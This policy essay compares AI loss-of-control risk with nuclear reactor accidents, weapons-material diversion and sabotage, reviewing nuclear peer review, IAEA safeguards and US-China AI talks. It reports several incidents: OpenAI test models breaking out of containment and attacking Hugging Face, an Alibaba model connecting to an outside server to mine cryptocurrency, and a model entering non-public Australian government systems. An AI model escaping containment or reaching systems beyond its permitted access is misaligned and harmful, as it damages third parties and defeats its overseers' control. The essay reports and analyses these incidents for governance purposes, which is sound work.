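# Whether AI misalignment risk resembles a reactor accident or weapons diversion

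## Three nuclear dangers and the question they raise for AI

Nuclear governance, meaning the treaties, agencies and national laws that deal with nuclear technology, handles reactor accidents differently from the secret use of nuclear material for bombs. A reactor's owner wants to avoid an accident as much as its neighbours do, so international accident prevention relies mainly on visits and advice from other people in the industry. A state that wants a bomb has reason to hide its plans, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check the state's declarations independently.

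Proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI borrow from both traditions, but one danger they address, people losing control of an AI system, is hard to place in either. A developer, the company or state body that trains a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time), does not want to lose control of that model. Why would it cheat on an agreement to prevent that? And if it has no reason to cheat, why would its rivals need to inspect it?

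### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go to that location rather than to collect the coin.

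Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed what some observers regard as the first real case. During a test of how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models hacked the surrounding infrastructure, broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). The immediate harm was limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for more serious cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July incident falls well short of that standard.

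Misalignment, a property of a system, often accompanies loss of control, which happens to the people around it. But the coin-collecting agent was misaligned and harmless. Conversely, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

Deliberate misuse is a separate danger, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm and the system complies. In March 2026 developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency after it had connected to an outside server without authorisation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026). This was misalignment because the model acted on its own initiative, but it would have been misuse if a thief had instructed the model to do it. At the British AI safety summit of 2023, more than 20 nations,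 including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from both intentional misuse and unintentional misalignment, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). The two categories can overlap, since someone could build or instruct a system specifically to weaken human control.

### Accident, diversion, and theft or sabotage

The IAEA's safety and security glossary (2022) defines an accident as "any unintended event", including operating errors and equipment failures, with consequences that matter for protection against radiation. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and limiting their harm. Nobody wants an accident, since the operator loses its plant and the public is exposed to radiation, sometimes across a border. Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 are examples. The safety regime addresses the risk that the operator is not competent. The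 host state, where the reactor stands, licenses and supervises the plant under its own law. Between countries, the main instrument is peer review, in which experts from the same field examine an operator or regulator, usually by invitation and without penalties.

Diversion occurs when a state secretly takes declared nuclear material out of peaceful use to make weapons. The host state wants this to happen and other states suffer from it, so the regime cannot rely on that government's promise. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that no diversion has happened. The agency cannot punish anyone, but its inspectors' findings go to a board of 35 member states, which can refer a suspected violation to the UN Security Council. Wasil and colleagues contrast this system with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union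 belonged to that treaty but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

The remaining danger is that someone steals nuclear material or sabotages a plant. Nuclear security protects material and facilities against such people, who may be outsiders or insiders, meaning people with authorised access who act against the organisation that granted it. The security regime relies on the operator and the host state, which are both victims here, to protect their own property. It treats individuals, including employees, as potential threats, and uses barriers that slow intruders down, limits on access, and rules that give each worker only the information the job requires.

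| Danger | Who wants the event | Who suffers from it | Whom the regime distrusts | Main kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident | Nobody | The operator, its workers and the public, sometimes other countries | The operator, for its competence rather than its intentions | National licensing; peer review between countries |
| Diversion | The host state | Other states | The host state | Verification by IAEA inspectors |
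| Theft or sabotage | An outsider or an insider | The operator, the host state and the public | Individuals who have access or seek it | Physical protection and access limits under the host state's authority |

The borders between these regimes are partly a matter of convention. The IAEA acknowledges that there is no exact dividing line between safety and security. It says security deals with "intentional actions by people", while safety deals with harm from radiation whatever the cause. Protection of material for non-proliferation falls outside both sets of standards, and safeguards have their own glossary. The word "safeguards" also has different meanings. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Safeguards*, the domestic sense covers material accounting, security equipment and guards. The IAEA uses the word to mean verifying that states honour their commitments to peaceful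 use. A politician who asks for "safeguards" on AI could therefore mean measures to protect the developer or measures to protect others from it.

### Who gains, who loses and what a check is for

An interest structure is the pattern of who gains and who loses from a feared event and from the effort to prevent it. The table covers only the event, but for AI, who gains and loses from prevention may matter more. A reactor operator that dreads a meltdown still pays for each extra pump and each day of shutdown, so it can sincerely want safety but spend too little on it. AI developers face a similar temptation, and competition makes it stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the belief that early adoption brings a lasting advantage, and the pressure on those who deploy AI to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

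This suggests a possible solution to the opening puzzle. Suppose rival developers agree to pause whenever a model fails a certain safety test. Each would hate to lose control of its model, but might also think its own engineers are careful enough to continue, and hope that the others stop. Such a developer has a motive to cheat even though it does not want the disaster. Much of the disagreement between the competing views is about how strong this motive is and whether fear of the disaster outweighs it.

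The answer decides what kind of check an agreement needs. Peer reviewers assess whether a plant's operators are good at their work and give them advice, relying on the operators to talk frankly about their mistakes. Verification inspectors check whether a party is keeping its promise. They assume it may try to cheat, so they have to reach a sound conclusion even when the host is lying, and that conclusion may become evidence against the host. Neither method does the other's job well. Reviewers who visit a cheat will mostly see what the cheat chooses to show them, while inspectors who visit an honest but careless operator may account for every gram of material in a plant that is close to an accident.

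AI has candidates for both roles, friendly reviewer and inspector. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Experts from other developers could review one much as nuclear experts review a reactor's procedures. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company. They might work as friendly reviewers or as inspectors, depending largely on whether the company picks them and whether it can keep their findings private.

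OpenAI's July incident does not fit neatly into any one row of the table. OpenAI did not want it, which suggests an accident. Hugging Face reasonably treated it as a crime, reporting the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI testing organisation Palisade Research, told reporters that the models "understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out" and did it anyway. That is closer to how people describe a disloyal employee than a failed valve. But the IAEA's account of security refers to actions by people, and the attacker was software. Diversion seems the poorest fit, because no state took anything. But if a treaty had required OpenAI to contain such tests, foreign governments would have had to decide how far to trust the company's own account of the breach.

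### How the comparison entered the AI debate

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, officials and technologists turned to nuclear weapons as a precedent, as Klyman and Piliero recount in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). Within months, leading scientists had signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful future systems in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). On 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, China Daily reported in *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, also backed global regulation of AI safety, SBS reported in *There are growing calls for a global AI watchdog*.

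These early proposals combined several jobs. OpenAI's proposed authority would inspect systems and require audits, which are safeguards powers in the nuclear field. It would use these powers to test compliance with safety standards, whereas member states need not follow the IAEA's safety standards. It would also have some authority over levels of security, which nuclear governance leaves largely to the host state. Altman separately suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a domestic body that licenses power plants.

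*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear experience and sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation. Lessons from regulating nuclear power plants appear mainly under domestic regulation, and debate about an "IAEA for AI" appears under international institutions. A treaty against loss of control fits more than one category because it addresses a safety problem through an agreement between rival states. Hatz also says the nuclear analogy "is not monolithic" and defends its use against critics who think the two technologies are too different to compare.

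Politicians still compare AI to nuclear technology. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to set up, by the following year, a multilateral framework with independent and credible oversight, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). He linked the request to keeping humanity in control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, however, opposed global control over AI in an interview with RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над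 искусственным интеллектом* (2026). The US government has leaned towards trusting developers. In September, The Brussels Times adds, President Donald Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

### Four views of loss of control

Some people liken loss of control over AI to a reactor accident. They argue that developers share an interest in avoiding it, so an agreement should help them learn from one another without making them afraid to speak openly. Others liken it to the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, because a developer or its host state may secretly break agreed limits to gain an advantage, regardless of how it views the possible result. A third group starts from theft and sabotage and treats the AI system itself as a potential insider threat, which developers and governments share an interest in stopping. Sceptics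 hold that no nuclear model fits, because AI differs too much from nuclear technology in who builds it and what inspectors could count.

The disagreement is partly about whether rivals who all fear loss of control would act alike, and whether outsiders can judge a developer's competence as well as its intent. The nuclear record is also relevant, because operators who wanted safety had to decide how much of the truth to tell, and governments had two chances to adopt binding international safety rules, after Chernobyl and after Fukushima. AI adds the question of whether the system being guarded could itself carry out the diversion, which nuclear inspectors never faced because uranium has no aims of its own. The answers determine whom a treaty would inspect and whether the host state could refuse.

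## The view that loss of control resembles a reactor accident

People who liken loss of control to a reactor accident begin with what the developer itself would lose. Their argument has four steps:

1. Losing control of an AI system would harm its developer and host state as well as everyone else.
2. Nobody would gain by causing it.
3. A developer that loses control will therefore have lacked knowledge or care, not good intentions.
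4. Review by others in the field supplies knowledge and encourages care, provided that developers can admit mistakes without fear of punishment.

In August 2019 a contributor to an internet forum on AI risk asked why people all agree that they do not want nuclear accidents but cannot agree the same about AI accidents. Leaving aside military uses of AI, the contributor found the usual comparison with nuclear weapons strange, because states build weapons on purpose, and thought Chernobyl seemed a better one. The contributor expected the answer that developers would trade safety for more capable systems, and asked whether that had happened with nuclear technology. One person replied that governments had raced to build the bomb despite its dangers. Another replied that people who all want to avoid accidents can still disagree about how much to give up to prevent them.

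The idea later found wider support. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, argued that competing companies and countries could share some safety research out of self-interest, since none of them benefits from an AI incident.

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Zhong Yan (2026) treated the attack as an accident in *Who Will Take the Blame for AI Possibly Getting Out of Control?*, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Zhong wrote that the models bore no malice. They were trying to complete a test and removed whatever stood in the way, like an exam candidate who leaves the hall to search the teacher's office for the answers. OpenAI's researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to find the limit of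 their hacking ability, and relied on a barrier against direct internet access to contain them. Engineers at other developers could usefully ask who approved this setup, how thoroughly anyone had tested the barrier, and how soon staff noticed the breach.

But Zhong also blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and called the incident an example of what that preference leads to. This is awkward for a method that relies on frankness, because a developer that reports an accident frankly may give its country's rivals an argument against it.

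Some American developers also say they fear losing control. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on leading firms to slow down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman wanted safety measures to catch up, as companies reported more cases of AI agents "going rogue". Amodei also asked for outside audits and coordinated international guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). These statements support the first two steps of the argument more strongly than the third, because an executive who asks the whole industry to slow down may be unwilling to do so alone, even if he understands the danger and cares about it.

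### How nuclear peer review works

The American nuclear industry took up peer review after an accident that a warning might have prevented. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the state of the reactor cut back its emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but nobody passed a clear warning to the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open there too, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted. Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and examine one another's plants.

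An INPO evaluation team, usually 15 to 20 people, combines INPO staff with experienced employees on loan from other utilities. It studies the plant's incident reports and performance figures before spending about two weeks on site. There, its members watch crews in the control room and on a simulator, follow maintenance jobs, walk through the plant looking for leaks and disorder, and interview everyone from technicians to managers. They compare what they see with INPO's own objectives, which describe excellent practice rather than the legal minimum.

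The team reviews its findings with the plant's managers, who can correct factual errors, and then gives the utility's chief executive the findings and a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. The utility writes a plan to fix the problems, and about two years later the next team checks whether it has fixed them. INPO does not publish the report, and it cannot fine a utility or close a plant.

Chernobyl persuaded operators elsewhere to do something similar. In May 1989 delegates from 29 countries met in Moscow to set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with the chairman of Britain's largest utility and the Soviet minister of atomic energy as joint hosts. WANO carried out its first peer review in 1992, at Paks in Hungary. It did not require members to undergo reviews until 2006, and it took until 2010 to visit every commercial nuclear plant in the world. That pace should worry supporters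 of an AI equivalent, because reactor designs change over decades, whereas a leading AI developer may release several models in a year.

Governments have their own version, the IAEA's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART), which began work in the early 1980s. After a government invites the agency to a plant, agency staff make a preparatory visit, often about a year before the main review. The main team examines management, training, operations, maintenance, radiation protection, chemistry and emergency plans against the IAEA's safety standards. It sorts its findings into recommendations, milder suggestions, and good practices that other plants might copy. About 18 months later, a smaller team returns and judges whether the plant has resolved each problem, made satisfactory progress or done too little.

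| | INPO evaluation | WANO peer review | OSART mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the team | Membership | Membership | An invitation from the host government |
| Who visits | INPO staff and employees of other American utilities | Employees of other operators, mostly from abroad | IAEA staff and foreign experts, including some regulators |
| Time on site | About two weeks | Two to three weeks | Up to three weeks |
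| How often | About every two years | About every four years | When the government asks |
| Who sees the report | The utility and INPO; the national regulator can read it | The operator and WANO | The host government; the public after 90 days, unless the government objects |
| Pressure afterwards | Grades known to fellow executives; insurance costs | Attention from other operators' executives | Publicity and the return visit |

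In all three, the visitors have done the work themselves and can recognise a badly run control room even when its paperwork is in order. The plant's staff have reason to talk to them, since the visitors cannot prosecute anyone and face the same problems in their own jobs. But outsiders learn little. A country that wants to know whether a neighbour's reactor is safe cannot read the WANO report, and it sees an OSART report only if the host government asked for a mission and let the agency publish the result.

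### Why operators put pressure on one another

INPO had few formal powers, yet American utilities spent heavily to satisfy it. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained why in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO's first decade and a half. Operators had learned from Three Mile Island that the public and the government would hold the whole industry responsible for one company's accident. New rules and delays fell on careful and careless utilities alike. Each operator's fortunes therefore depended on the worst-run plant in the country, which made the operators "hostages of each other".

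On this account, the pressure comes from embarrassment in front of peers. INPO's president, Zack Pate, told chief executives at their annual meetings how their plants compared with the others. An executive whose plant had a poor grade sat among people whose business he was putting at risk. Utilities also had a financial incentive to improve, because their mutual insurer considered the grades when setting premiums.

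Rees also described a case in which embarrassment was not enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Pate then took INPO's criticisms to the utility's board of directors, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on a regulator that could close a plant. AI developers who took only INPO as their model would be copying the peer review without the regulator.

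President Trump, Elon Musk, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 on self-regulation, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor, and have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

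Sending reports to the board resembles INPO's practice of bypassing the plant manager to report bad news to the top of the company. But the steps that Rugaber and colleagues list do not include visits by engineers from one company to another, or grades that rival executives would see. They leave open the possibility of making the steps law, but until that happens no regulator enforces them.

Executives also disagree about whether they are hostages of each other. Rugaber and colleagues reported that when others at the same meeting called for caution, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the fears and stressed each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products. A company that takes this view has little reason to have its best engineers work on a competitor's mistakes. The utilities Rees studied changed their minds after a partial meltdown, but the July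 attack did limited harm and may not have been enough to change the minds of AI developers.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have taken some first steps that fit the accident view. Their officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries were discussing guardrails again in September 2026. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, and the next round of the dialogue was set for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that the White House called the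 talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and that some observers compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

It is less clear that either government was mainly concerned about loss of control. According to China's account of the September talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). The governments may therefore want the channel to address hacking and fraud as much as runaway systems.

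Trump rejected anything broader. During the visit, Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) reported that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The day after Xi left, Trump compared fears about AI to hoaxes and told reporters that he would "rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described his position as unchanged.

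The two halves of this policy are compatible. A warning about an accident gives away little of a technical lead, whereas peer review requires the best operators to admit outside reviewers and lend their best staff to the others. Trump's reason for refusing peer review is that the leader has the most to lose from it. INPO's stronger members accepted it because a weak member could ruin them. To accept peer review, the American government would have to believe the same about Chinese developers.

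Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He presented the dialogue as protection against shared risks and misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That agenda is closer to peer review than an alert channel is. But China's public summary of the September agreement did not list those subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

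At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Trump said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and that China's short record of the meeting gave little more detail. Bessent was more specific, but about weapons, saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

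As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would require an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one. One of OpenAI's disclosures shows how hard it is to decide which incidents should qualify. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington should have told Beijing, because the harm was slight but the same behaviour in a more capable model might do more harm. Washington would not have had to report the event under a threshold based on damage, but a threshold based on behaviour might produce alerts every week.

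EconoTimes also reported Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one country could mistake a technical failure in the other for an attack if the two lack shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond. If the models in the Hugging Face case had broken into a Chinese company's servers, Chinese investigators would at first have seen an intrusion from the United States. An early call could prevent a dangerous response only if the Chinese government believed it.

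A working channel would still do only part of what nuclear peer review does. It would resemble the duty to report reactor accidents that states accepted by convention in 1986, after Chernobyl. Gilad Abiri, in the Caixin article *The China-US AI Dialogue: What to Discuss Next* (2026), called the September agreement a good first step but observed that notification starts to work only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, much as INPO and WANO teams review nuclear plants before an accident happens.

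### What rivals could safely share

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* published a more alarming account of the danger than Zhong's. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), signed Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI capability, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. It adds that such risks cross borders and that no country could contain or respond to them alone. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may still take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

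Qing Yuan gives an example of how poor communication spreads harm, which parallels the warning that never reached Three Mile Island. Countries have different rules on which software flaws to report, how serious a flaw must be and when to disclose it. According to the essay, single defects in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and the conflicting rules delayed the response.

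Qing Yuan's remedies are more cautious than the diagnosis. The essay recommends that governments build trust through practical projects, starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and that they respect each country's right to choose its own form of regulation. Qing Yuan does not call for slower development, and blames export controls and exclusive clubs of countries for the lack of trust that blocks joint risk assessment. Such an agreement would leave the host state in charge, as in nuclear safety, but working together on flood forecasts would teach engineers little about containing an AI agent.

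Technical work on AI safety is harder to share because some of it also helps to build more capable systems. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judged possible subjects by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They saw promise in research on verification mechanisms and on shared protocols for developing and testing AI safely. Discussing the US-China talks, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggested that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, but he warned that distrust could hinder even those, EconoTimes reported.

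Developers could take part in a modest form of peer review by describing how they isolate a model during a dangerous test, or who has the authority to stop the test, without handing over the model. A review team from the World Association of Nuclear Operators sees much more, including crews at work and the plant's record of its failures. The closest AI equivalent would be watching a developer's engineers train and test an unreleased model, and that access would be especially valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service.

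### Civil reactors and the military race

Critics of the accident view can reply that civil reactor operators were never racing for military advantage. In the 1980s most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a well-run plant in one state took no customers from a plant in another, and its operator lost almost nothing by sharing a better maintenance routine. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and their governments expect military benefits from the winner. While praising the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent told interviewers that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips earlier that week. A Chinese developer might reasonably doubt that American reviewers had come only to help. The forum contributor of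 2019 avoided this problem by leaving out military uses, but a treaty could not leave them out.

However, nuclear operators cooperated despite military rivalry. When WANO met in Moscow in 1989, the Soviet and Western governments still had thousands of nuclear warheads ready for use against each other. Their plant operators could exchange advice on running a control room because it does not help anyone build a missile.

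Rivals have even cooperated over accidents with nuclear weapons. On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. Each also agreed to maintain its own precautions against accidental or unauthorised use, but neither gained a right to visit the other's missile crews or judge whether those precautions were good enough.

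The objection therefore limits the accident view without defeating it. States in a military race can warn each other and exchange general advice, and the channel agreed in September 2026 is one such arrangement. But they are unlikely to let a rival's experts watch their most advanced work, which is how peer review tests competence. The military objection is much weaker within each country, because American developers could examine one another, and Chinese developers could do the same, without opening a laboratory to a foreign power. They would still have to trust commercial competitors with their secrets, which Rees's utilities never had to do.

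## The view that it resembles diversion of nuclear material

People who liken loss of control to diversion start from the race between developers. They agree that no developer wants to lose control of its AI, but they argue that a developer that trains a more capable model, faster than rivals or in secret, does so on purpose, expects to gain from it and may wish to hide it. They think a treaty must provide a way to detect such training, whatever outcome the developer hopes for.

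Speed limits work on the same principle. A speeding driver does not want to crash, but the police still measure the car's speed because speeding saves the driver time and makes a crash more likely.

A state that diverts plutonium wants a bomb, while a developer that breaks a limit on training wants a powerful system that obeys it but risks getting one that does not. The developer's rivals lose either way, because an obedient system gives the developer power over them and an uncontrolled one endangers everyone, including them. They therefore have as much reason to look for a secret training run as the neighbours of a state have to look for diverted plutonium.

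Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. No state has made a comparable promise about training AI models, so a developer that trains one in secret today is not cheating on any such agreement. The diversion view concerns what inspectors would have to check once governments had agreed on a limit.

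### How safeguards detect missing material

Safeguards begin when a state declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where, and describes the layout of each plant and the route material takes through it. Since 1992 the agency has asked for the design of a new plant as soon as a state decides to build it. Previously, a state could wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived.

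Plant operators keep accounts of nuclear material by measuring what comes in, what goes out and, at intervals, what remains. If the records list 500 kilograms but the operator measures only 497, the operator has to explain the missing three. Staff at a reactor can count the fuel assemblies one by one, but small measurement errors are unavoidable at a plant that handles powders and liquids, and someone could hide diversion within those errors by taking a little at a time.

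Seals and cameras monitor the material between inspectors' visits. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and a camera above a storage pond records anyone who moves the fuel. Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant itself, check the seals, count items and measure samples. They expect tricks, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists several, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection.

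Inspectors use two measures to decide how closely to inspect. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for material lost in manufacture. The conversion time is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The glossary's 2001 edition also gave goals for how soon inspectors should detect an abrupt diversion.

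| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in other unused forms, such as oxide | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

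Critics consider these figures too lenient. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, according to a paper from NPEC, a non-proliferation research centre. If so, a state could remove enough for a bomb without inspectors finding anything significant missing. The first row of the table also shows that a state could finish a bomb's metal parts weeks before the detection goal ran out. The negotiators of an AI treaty would likewise have to decide how large a training run matters and how quickly inspectors have to find it.

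To work out how a state could obtain material for a bomb, IAEA analysts consider which routes are technically plausible, regardless of the state's intentions. This approach appeals to supporters of the diversion view because outsiders cannot inspect an AI developer's intentions either.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites about twice a year and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had built much of it at sites it had never declared. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre that inspectors already visited, in buildings not on their list.

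Iraq had also tried to exploit the gaps between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb. Inspectors who came that November found the fuel still there. Allied bombing ended the project two months later.

The accounts had been correct but incomplete. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check accounts for both errors and omissions, and in May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can adopt. Those that do also report activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take swabs that may reveal traces of secret enrichment. The IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains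 in peaceful use only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol.

From the start, an AI treaty would have to require inspectors to check known data centres for forbidden training and to search for undeclared ones. Iraq passed inspections of its declared nuclear sites for years while running an undeclared weapons programme.

Neither of the leading AI powers, the United States and China, has been subject to the full safeguards system, because both are among the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. They offer the IAEA a list of civilian facilities from which it may choose some to inspect, and they can withdraw material from safeguards. For 2024 the agency could conclude only that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements permit, NEI Magazine reported. A government that could withdraw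 its data centres from inspection in the same way could easily cheat.

American and Soviet arms control is a closer precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side posted inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles but could not enter the plant. China has never accepted comparable inspection of its nuclear forces.

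### When cheating pays

Whether inspections deter a state depends on what it expects to gain. Let G be the gain from cheating successfully, S the penalty if others catch the cheat, and d the chance that they do. The state succeeds with probability 1 − d, so cheating does not pay when

d × S > (1 − d) × G, or equivalently d > G ÷ (G + S).

Suppose the gain from cheating is 10 and the penalty is 40, in the same units. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If the gain is 1,000 and the penalty remains 40, the chance has to exceed 1,000 ÷ 1,040, or about 96%.

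Some people do value an AI lead that highly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be "utterly decisive" in military competition. Moderately good inspections will not deter a government that agrees. The IAEA's glossary gives the example of a fresh fuel check with a 50% chance of catching gross defects. At those odds, a state that valued success at 1,000 would cheat unless the penalty exceeded 1,000.

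Economic sanctions would probably not be enough to deter a state from cheating. A threat to destroy its data centres might be, but only if its rivals could still carry it out. A state that already had a decisive lead could ignore the threat, so rivals have to detect the project before it succeeds. For a similar reason, the IAEA ties its detection goals to the time needed to convert nuclear material into weapon components.

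Inspectors are also more likely to find a secret project the longer it runs. If they have a 30% chance of finding it each year, and the years are independent, their chance over ten years is 97%. A faster project might escape the same inspectors. In practice the years would not be fully independent, because a site hidden well enough to escape one search may also escape the next. Even so, how quickly a covert project could succeed matters as much as how good the inspectors are.

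### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the fullest AI treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Misalignment is their main concern, yet they wrote the draft for governments that expect each other to cheat. They predict that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips.

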